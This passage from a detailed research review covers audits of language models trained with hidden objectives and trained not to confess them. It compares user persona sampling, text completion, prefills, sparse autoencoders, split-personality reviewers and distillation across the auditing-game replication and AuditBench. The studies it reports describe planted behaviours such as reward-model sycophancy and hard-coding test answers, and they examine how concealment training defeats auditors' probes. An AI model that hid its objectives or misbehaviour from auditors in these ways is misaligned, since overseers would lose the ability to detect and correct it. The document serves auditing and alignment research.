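or about one chance in 180,000. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the later rates as near zero and don't state them as counts, so it's worth allowing for a few successes.

| Successes in 100 samples | Probability if the true rate is 1.2% | Probability if the true rate is 11.4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.0006% |
| At most 1 | 66% | 0.008% |
| At most 2 | 88% | 0.05% |
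| At most 3 | 97% | 0.2% |

Even with three successes, the third-person results of the two studies would be very unlikely to share one underlying rate. The calculation treats 11.4% as exact, although it is an estimate, but this makes little difference. If the original rate were half as high, 100 samples would contain no successes only about 0.3% of the time.

The user persona's true success rate could easily be the same in the original game and the replication. The replication found no successes in 100 samples, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate up to about 3%, more than twice the original game's 1.2%. It would have needed about 250 samples without a success to show that its rate was below 1.2%.

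This uncertainty applies to the comparison between the studies. Within the replication, the user persona probe often revealed the objective before the concealment stage, so the drop after that stage is real. The later rate might be zero or 2%, which is a large difference for an auditor who can draw a thousand samples.

The calculation accounts for chance variation between samples but not for the choice of prompt, which can matter a great deal. Cywiński and colleagues tried many combinations of assistant reply and opening words for the user, and found that user persona sampling was highly sensitive to them. Even a thousand samples from one poor prompt would only give a precise estimate of how that prompt performs.

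The two studies may also have counted different things. The original counted samples that revealed information about the flaws, while the replication counted samples that mentioned reward models. The invented user who complained about decimal places reveals one of the flaws but never uses the words "reward model". A stricter count could lower the replication's rates somewhat, but it could hardly reduce 11.4% to nearly zero unless most of the original successes also revealed flaws without mentioning reward models.

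### What differed between the two models

| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
| Synthetic documents | Each began with a short tag | No tag |
| Later training | Example answers, then reinforcement learning | DPO throughout |
| Probes left out of training | User persona and third-person sampling | User persona and third-person sampling |
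| User persona sampling afterwards | 1.2% | Near zero |
| Third-person sampling afterwards | 11.4% | Near zero |

Any of the first three rows could matter, and nobody has changed one of them while keeping the others fixed.

The starting model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cywiński and colleagues' model with the encoded instruction was also built on Llama 3.3 70B, and it revealed its secret when writing as the user. Its concealment training was much narrower, so what the training covered may matter, although the two secrets are also very different.

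In the replication, the training attacks ran over several turns, adapted to the model and included prefills. A prefill begins the assistant's answer with the start of a confession, so to resist it the model must learn to steer away from the subject partway through a text. That skill might carry over to a user's turn or a plain paragraph better than a habit of refusing at the start of an answer would. Marks and colleagues also trained their model against attempts to get a confession, so this could explain the different results only if the replication's attacks were broader or more persistent, which is possible but unproven.

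The preferred answers may have mattered as much as the attacks. To produce them, the researchers had the model avoid all mention of reward models and AI research, whoever brought them up. A model could satisfy this training by avoiding the topic altogether, without learning to protect a secret. It would then avoid the topic in every persona, much as the secret word in Cywiński and colleagues' guessing game became unlikely wherever it would have fit. In that case, the persona hypothesis could be right about the original model and wrong about the replication, because the two models had learned different behaviors.

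DPO may also explain why the held-out probes failed, if it teaches concealment in a more general way than ordinary fine-tuning does. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on high-scoring answers in the exploitation stage, the model exploited the held-out flaws less often than before that stage, whereas DPO made it exploit them more often. But this comparison measured only exploitation, and the researchers suspect that it partly reflects a fault in how they filtered the data. Some examples in which a held-out flaw was relevant but unexploited may have stayed in, and fine-tuning on them would have taught the model to leave such flaws unexploited. The original model had also learned to exploit held-out flaws without DPO.

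The difference in document format seems to predict the opposite result. Marks and colleagues tagged their documents so that the model wouldn't reveal its goal when asked to continue an empty page. Without the tag, the replication's model should have revealed more in plain text, and perhaps it did before the concealment stage. The missing tag could only indirectly explain why the goal did not appear later. For example, the tag may have kept what the original model learned from documents separate from what it learned in conversation, so that training in one had less effect on the other.

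Some evidence suggests that training instilled the objective differently in the two models. The researchers gave each model news articles, one of which described a new preference and attributed it either to reward models or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. A model with the objective of pleasing reward models should follow the preference more often when it is attributed to them. For the Claude model, the difference between the two attributions grew by 11 percentage points over training. For Llama, the increase was small, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. Llama may have learned something closer to a collection of habits, which would leave less of a motive for the user persona to reveal.

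The Llama model and its data are public, so anyone with enough computing power could retrain it with the tag restored, or without prefills in the concealment stage, and run the two probes again. Only Anthropic could run the replication's exact prompts on the Claude model, because that model is not public.

### Evidence that the model still knows

Continued exploitation shows that the disposition survived. Several results suggest that the model can also still explain the disposition, an ability it could have lost while keeping the disposition itself.

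It is implausible that the concealment training removed the model's knowledge of the flaws, partly because of how the model was built. The researchers used LoRA to train each stage as a separate set of added weights, and froze the earlier sets before starting the next, so the concealment stage never altered the weights that had taught the model about the flaws. They then added all the sets together. Taking away the last set would give back the earlier model, which talked about reward models when Claude questioned it, though an outside auditor who received only the finished weights could not do this.

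Sheshadri and colleagues also analyzed the finished model with a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across the prompts from their training data, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active on the words where the model exploited a flaw, such as a needless decimal point, a population figure in brackets, a film recommendation or an appeal to vote. It was also active in the synthetic documents where they described the flaws or mentioned the fictional Oxford study that supposedly discovered them.

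This suggests that the model connects its habits with what it read about reward models. But in ordinary Llama, the feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and machine learning. Decimal points and population figures might activate it for that reason alone, although film recommendations and appeals to vote are harder to explain this way. The researchers knew what they were looking for and ran no auditing game, so they can't say whether a team without that knowledge would have picked this feature out of the list.

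### What the 96% in Split Personality Training refers to

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result. The method gives the model a second character meant to review its answers honestly. This character consists of added weights that are switched off while the model answers. After the answer, the software inserts a special marker, switches the weights on and adds a sentence that introduces the review. The model then reviews the answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail.

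Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews used for training. For each task, it wrote one system prompt that encouraged some kind of misbehaviour and another that didn't. It judged the answers knowing which prompt had produced each one, so its reviews contained information that a reader of the answer alone would lack. None of the training data contained the invented flaws. One version of the data came from ordinary Llama, and another came from the model with the hidden objective and left out every topic related to gaming a reward.

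The abstract compares 96% accuracy with a figure near 0% from Anthropic. This comparison needs some care because Dietz and colleagues tested the Llama replication, not the Claude model from the original game, although they call it Anthropic's organism. Also, the 96% is an average over answers that exploit a flaw and answers that don't, while the figure near 0% covers only exploiting answers. The results on a common scale are as follows.

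| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reviewing itself, without the added character | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Added character, trained on ordinary Llama's answers | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Added character, trained on the model's own answers | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |

The model without the added character passes every answer, so it scores 50% on an even mixture of exploiting and non-exploiting answers. Adding the character raises accuracy to 96% overall, and from 0% to 96.6% on the exploiting answers. The comparison with ordinary Llama is more informative about hidden knowledge. Llama was not trained on information about the flaws but still flags nearly half of the exploiting answers, presumably because chocolate in a salad dressing looks odd to any reader.

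Some of the remaining gap may come from better reviewing. Ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer, and the experiment did not include an ordinary Llama with the same training judging the same answers. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, Dietz and colleagues estimated how much such reviews depend on the model's own reasoning and how much on clues anyone could read. They mismatched the system prompts and the answers, and measured how much accuracy fell. Reviewers trained on Gemma's own answers lost 9.2 points, while those trained on another model's answers lost 4.5. The second group could only have been using outside clues, which leaves 4.7 points, about half of the 9.2, for the model's own reasoning. Dietz and colleagues call this estimate approximate.

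The written reviews are better evidence than the verdicts. They often mentioned the particular flaw and sometimes the fictional Oxford study. Skill at reviewing can't explain mentions of the study, because it exists only in the synthetic documents. Dietz and colleagues also switched on the added character in an empty conversation, where it had no answer to read clues from, and asked it about itself. It often listed the habits it had learned, including asking for tips in German and giving too many compliments in Chinese. The researchers give examples of these self-reports but no success rate.

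The best version shows that the knowledge is still in the weights and that fairly modest training can bring it out. The reviews don't show that the model was aware of the flaws while writing its answer. In the best version, the added weights are active while the model rereads the whole conversation, so its internal states differ from those it had when it wrote the answer. When the researchers kept the added weights off until the review began, the average fell to 84.8% with ordinary Llama's data and 87.3% with the model's own.

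The 96% detection rate would also be less useful to an auditor if exploitation were rare, because the best version wrongly fails 4.7% of clean answers. If one answer in a hundred exploited a flaw, only about 17% of the answers it failed would be real exploits.

### Other ways to get the model to report on itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter (a set of added weights) to make any of these copies describe its behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the auditing-game replication, which they had not used in training. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a flaw held out of the exploitation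 stage. None of the answers disclosed that the model was trying to please reward models.

So this method revealed many of the habits but not the objective that links them, perhaps because each training copy had only one behaviour to report. Adapters like this can also produce false confessions. In *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a misleading opening to the answer made models with the adapter report the wrong behaviour nearly every time. A list of sixteen specific and peculiar habits is unlikely to be right by accident, but an auditor who didn't know the habits beforehand would need to check each one against what the model does.

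Asking the finished model about its objective is much less informative. Cooney and colleagues asked it and ordinary Llama a series of yes-or-no questions. For 11 of these, an honest answer from the trained model would have pointed to its objective. It denied 8 and admitted 3. It agreed that it had a hidden objective and a goal it wasn't meant to disclose, but so did ordinary Llama, which has no such goal. The trained model also claimed to have a secret plan to take over the world.

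The trained model's denials were more concentrated on one subject than its admissions were. Seven of the 11 questions mentioned reward models, and it denied six of those. When asked whether it aimed to behave however it believed reward models would rate highly, ordinary Llama answered yes and the trained model answered no. There were only a handful of questions, but this is the pattern one would expect if the concealment training had taught the model to avoid one subject and had done little to teach it to conceal hidden goals in general.

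## Fifty-six models trained not to confess

The original auditing-game model and its replication differed in several ways, so it is hard to say why the held-out probes worked on one and failed on the other. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri and colleagues, separates some of the possible causes. Its 56 models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling the behaviour, and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An automated auditor investigates every model. The concealment training again left out two attack families, user persona sampling and text completion.

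### How the models learned to misbehave and to hide it

Every model plays PRISM-4, an assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another hard-codes the expected answers when it can't solve a programming problem.

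Half of the models learned from demonstrations. Llama was trained on 3,000 conversations in which a version of Claude played PRISM-4 and showed the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary conversations. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents per behaviour about researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, so they were trained on descriptions of the behaviour rather than examples of it. The documents were meant to mention that PRISM-4 denies the behaviour, but the models still admitted to it.

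To get material for the concealment training, one model questioned Claude, again acting as PRISM-4, until Claude confessed. Another model then rewrote each confession to remove any mention of the behaviour or related subjects. If the questioner had prefilled the reply, the rewrite had to keep those words and finish the sentence innocently. These attacks had worked on Claude, but not necessarily on the Llama models it stood in for.

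Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate the rewritten replies. For each rewritten reply y to a conversation x, it minimises

−log P(y | x)

The model never sees a confession during this training. Confessions become less likely only because the rewritten replies take up more of the probability.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the confessions, as examples of what to avoid. It measures how much more likely a reply has become since the start of the training,

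h = log [P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

where P₀ is the model before this stage. It then minimises

1 − σ(β × (h − z)) for a rewritten reply

1 − σ(β × (z − h)) for a confession

Here z is a reference level that reflects how far the model has drifted overall. The first loss falls as the rewritten reply becomes more likely, and the second falls as the confession becomes less likely. With β at 0.1, the value used here, the second loss levels off slowly. If z is zero, a confession that has become 22,000 times less likely still has a loss of 0.27, compared with 0.5 at the start. The DPO used in the auditing-game replication also penalises confessions, but it scores a preferred and a rejected answer together, while KTO scores each reply separately.

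### Confessions before and after

Sheshadri and colleagues report in their benchmark announcement how often the models described their behaviour when tested with 50 questions and prefills.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Before concealment training | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 9% | About 1% |
| Documents | About 51% | About 2% |

SFT reduced confessions less than KTO did. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) later asked the document-trained models the 50 questions. With a system prompt that gave only the PRISM-4 identity, the SFT models confessed about 4% of the time. With a system prompt that pressed for disclosure, the SFT models confessed 22% of the time and the KTO models 0.3%.

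The behaviours themselves survived in all 56 models, according to a judge model that scored each of them on 50 scenarios.

The prefill test was easier to pass than it appears. Sheshadri and colleagues describe its 50 prefills as held out, but at least seven match, word for word, prefills on the list that the questioner had to copy from when generating the training conversations. Some of the measured resistance is therefore to openings that the models may have been trained on. The overlap doesn't affect the results for user persona sampling or text completion.

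The 9% figure in the table also matters for interpreting later failures. Most demonstration-trained models rarely described their behaviour even before anyone trained them to hide it, although prefills got some of them to confess. If a model can't describe what it does, a failed attempt to make it confess is weak evidence of concealment.

### An automated auditor

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, running as an agent that chooses what to try next. In one set-up it has only ordinary chat, in which it can write system prompts and hold long conversations. Each of the other 12 set-ups adds one tool. The auditor investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeds if a judge model decides that any guess captures the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for every model and set-up, so each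 tool's average comes from 896 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a simple version of prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion barely changed the average, which stayed between 34.5% and 35.0%. The averages vary slightly between accounts of the study, and the figure for chat alone is about 37% in the announcement.

The same three probes succeeded much more often when a helper model wrote the inputs. Success rose to 51.6% for prefills, 53.2% for user persona sampling and 58.0% for text completion. The agent could give the helper a hint about what to look for, and got back 20 or 100 varied inputs along with the target model's continuations. The improvement came from trying many more inputs, and more varied ones, than the agent tried by itself, rather than from using a more capable model, since the helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5.

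Prefills trailed user persona sampling by only 1.6 points and text completion by 6.4, although the concealment training covered prefills and left out the other two probes. If the training had simply blocked prefills, the gaps should have been much larger. But audit success is a much less direct measure of resistance than the share of replies that disclose a secret, because an audit can succeed without a confession. A prefill may lead a model to mention a subject that the agent then investigates through chat, and the agent can identify flattery when the model flatters it.

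### Results under each kind of training

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with SFT, but in only 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with KTO. In the second group, none of the tools detectably helped. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and with 224 runs per tool, chance would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good tools more than half the time.

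The 22.2% success rate is also close to the 21.4% an agent would get by always finding three of the 14 behaviours and never finding the rest. Flattery, self-promotion and trying to form an emotional bond with the user all show up in ordinary replies, and the agent reliably finds them by chatting. The real results may not divide so neatly, but the low average could come mostly from behaviours the agent observed without eliciting anything hidden.

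KTO didn't have this effect on every model. Text completion with the helper still found the behaviour in 82.6% of runs on document-trained models with KTO. Both groups had the same kind of concealment training, so whether text completion worked evidently depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviours.

The most likely reason is the format of that earlier training. Synthetic documents and text-completion inputs both lack chat markers, so a document-trained model can respond with text like the reports it read about PRISM-4. The concealment training used conversations and may have barely affected what the model writes outside them. In tests of the tool without an agent, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models only the opening word of a letter and let them continue.

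This explanation makes text completion's failure on the demonstration-trained models harder to interpret, because those models never read documents about their behaviour and text completion may have had little to bring out even before the concealment training. The published comparison covers the 56 models only after that training, so it lacks the earlier success rates needed to calculate carry-over ratios. Auditing the models after they learned their behaviours but before they learned to hide them would supply those rates.

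The comparison between SFT and KTO is cleaner, because it holds fixed how the models learned their behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that KTO made models substantially harder to audit than SFT did, consistently across behaviours and tools. User persona sampling and text completion both beat chat on demonstration-trained models with SFT, but on those with KTO, tools that had helped elsewhere often reduced the agent's success. So penalising confessions made probes that were absent from the training less useful, at least for some models. This is the benchmark's best evidence of carry-over, though the penalty may have changed more than how readily the models confess.

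The result for document-trained models with KTO also differs from the auditing-game replication, where third-person sampling almost stopped working after concealment training. The agent had an advantage over that test because it could collect 100 varied continuations at a time and follow up any hint. A behaviour such as flattery is also much simpler to explain than a hidden motive that links dozens of habits.

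How much activation-reading tools helped also depended on the training. An activation oracle, which describes a model's activations in words, beat chat on eight of the 14 behaviours for document-trained models with SFT. The largest gain was on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent never found this behaviour in 16 runs with chat, but found it in 14 with the oracle, three with a sparse autoencoder, and all 16 with user persona sampling using the helper. Activation tools helped less on demonstration-trained models and on models with KTO, so reading a model's internal states did not reliably get around its concealment training.

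### A trigger revealed by invented users

A model with the behaviour called Contextual Optimism can reveal it without confessing. The model offers nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor who doesn't mention Anthropic sees nothing unusual. The agent rarely found the behaviour through chat, and none of the tools that use activations helped.

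With user persona sampling and the helper, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and in all 16 on the demonstration-trained one. When the models wrote the user's turn, they kept inventing people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from various AI companies, compared the replies and saw the favouritism.

The invented users revealed who triggers the behaviour, but not what the behaviour is. The concealment training removed statements in which the assistant discussed its own behaviour, but it wasn't designed to suppress details about users, such as their employer. This could be a general weakness of training against confession, because the people who write the training data can only remove disclosures they recognise.

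The demonstration-trained model's result is also surprising because its original training calculated the loss only on the assistant's messages, so nothing directly taught it to write messages from users at Anthropic. It may have inferred who the users were from the assistant's replies, some of which would have addressed the user as an Anthropic researcher. Whatever the cause, a model can learn about the users in its training conversations even when its developer trains it only on the assistant's replies.

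This is one case, and the behaviour suits the probe unusually well because a user can reveal an Anthropic affiliation in half a sentence. It's harder to imagine what an invented user would say to reveal that a model makes up citations.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

A failed audit might mean that the model resisted the tool or that the agent used it badly. To tell which, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on a fixed set of inputs and asked a judge that knew the planted behaviour whether each output would help an auditor find it. In a harder version, a model that didn't know the behaviour read all the outputs at once and made ten guesses at it. Several tools produced good evidence in these tests but didn't improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

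Part of the gap exists because the agent underused its tools. It typically tried user persona sampling five to ten times, then went back to chatting, even when instructed to use the tool often. It also chose poor prefills, which tended to begin the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper fixes both problems by generating a large batch of inputs at once, which explains why the same probes could look useless in one set-up and valuable in another.

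Extra information could also distract the agent. In one set-up, it received summaries of conversations held by Petri, another automated auditor, whose standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage. The agent found behaviours that appeared in those conversations, including some that develop over many turns, but missed others that it would have found by chatting. Overall, it did about as well as with chat alone. On the hardest models, agents with an additional tool often did worse than agents without it because of such distractions.

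Even a relevant clue didn't always lead the agent to the right guess. For the model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed the agent features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't give the model an impossible problem to solve. The clue is easy to recognise if you already know the behaviour, but it is much harder to work out the behaviour from the clue.

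A later study shows how much a better tool can change the result. One of the original tools steered the models' activations towards honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced it with a tool that used a different method of steering and a new set of contrasting examples. These are the success rates on document-trained models, over both kinds of concealment training:

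| Set-up | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| No steering | About 42–44% |
| Original honesty steering | About 35–39% |
| New honesty steering | About 83–91% |

Anyone who relied on the original tool might have concluded that these models could resist honesty steering. The new tool's results cover only document-trained models, so they don't show whether it would work on the demonstration-trained models with KTO, where no tool in the original benchmark helped.

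Sheshadri and colleagues tuned settings such as steering strength on 12 models, all trained with SFT, and then used them on every model. Some of the tools' drop in performance on KTO models could therefore come from settings that don't suit those models. An auditor of a real model would face the same difficulty, because they could only tune their tools on models whose secrets somebody already knows.

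### What KTO may have removed

The KTO models may rarely confess because they conceal what they know about their own behaviour, or because the training damaged that knowledge. Either would produce the same low confession rates. Better elicitation might eventually reveal what a model conceals, but if the model no longer knows how it behaves, an auditor has to observe the behaviour directly.

Prasanna and colleagues investigated this with distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce another's outputs. The students were copies of ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, trained on the document-trained models' answers to everyday questions, including the probabilities those models gave to alternative words. The researchers hoped a student would pick up the hidden behaviour faster than the habit of concealing it. This table gives average confession rates, using the highest rate each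 student reached during training.

| Teacher's concealment training | System prompt during the test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | PRISM-4 identity only | 4% | 16% |
| SFT | Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| SFT | Presses for disclosure | 22% | 65% |
| KTO | Presses for disclosure | 0.3% | 7% |

Taking the highest rate makes the students look better than they are, though Prasanna and colleagues report that their conclusions don't depend on it. To check that distillation wasn't producing false confessions, they also distilled a student from a teacher with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, this student's answers matched the behaviour at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, self-promotion and emotional bonding, they matched up to 16.5% of the time, apparently because models often make up a goal of this sort when pressed for one.

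The SFT models had evidently kept a good deal of information about their behaviours, which they passed on even when the researchers removed every training answer that visibly showed the behaviour. The KTO models passed on much less. Prasanna and colleagues think KTO more likely damaged the models' self-knowledge than taught them stronger concealment. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, on prompts where a confession had already begun. The descriptions named the behaviour 32–41% of the time for the SFT models and 5–6% for the KTO models.

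The KTO models also showed their behaviours more often on everyday questions than the SFT models did, sometimes where the behaviour made no sense. The animal-welfare model, when asked to edit a sentence about a restaurant, added a rambling aside about where the ingredients came from. The model sceptical of AI regulation, when asked to name a film, produced a nearly incoherent passage about technological governance. An auditor could learn something from such transcripts without getting a confession.

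Other evidence points towards concealment. Some students of the KTO models confessed more at first and then less as distillation continued, which is what would happen if they learned about the behaviour first and the habit of hiding it later. Prasanna and colleagues can't rule out concealment. The descriptions of the activations don't settle the question either, because training a model to avoid a subject might make it represent that subject less strongly at the point where it would otherwise confess, without erasing it.

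A mistake in the original KTO data adds to the uncertainty. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. Models trained on this data sometimes finished their answer and then wrote an invented reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues found such replies, almost all from KTO models, in 20.3% of the 11,060 audit transcripts they checked. The error matters especially for a benchmark that includes user persona sampling, because it changes how the models treat the boundary between the two speakers. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of invented replies on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The confession rates of 1% and 2% after KTO were measured before the correction.

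### Other base models and less artificial secrets

The main audits used only Llama 3.3 70B, so the differences between training methods could partly reflect that model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same behaviours into Qwen3 14B and found that the resulting models displayed them and seldom confessed to them.

*WaXup* (2026) used the Qwen models to test a method of training models to describe their own hidden behaviours. Compared with a baseline, the method raised the share of descriptions that named the behaviour by 5.1 points (a 28% relative increase) for demonstration-trained models with SFT and by 7.3 points (44%) for those with KTO, which implies final rates of about 23% and 24%. So on Qwen, a method that draws on the model's knowledge of itself worked about equally well after either kind of concealment training. If KTO had destroyed that knowledge, the second rate should have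 been much lower. Qwen is a different and smaller base model, so this result doesn't contradict what Prasanna and colleagues found on Llama, but it makes it risky to treat the damage as a general effect of KTO.

Each of these models, on either base, is a narrow fine-tune with one deliberately planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may make the models easier to audit, and the same objection applies to Cywiński and colleagues' models. The probes that worked best here benefited directly from the narrow training, because they often brought out the subject matter of the fine-tuning data. Nobody would have written 40,000 documents about an accidental fault in a commercial model, so text completion might have much less to reproduce there.
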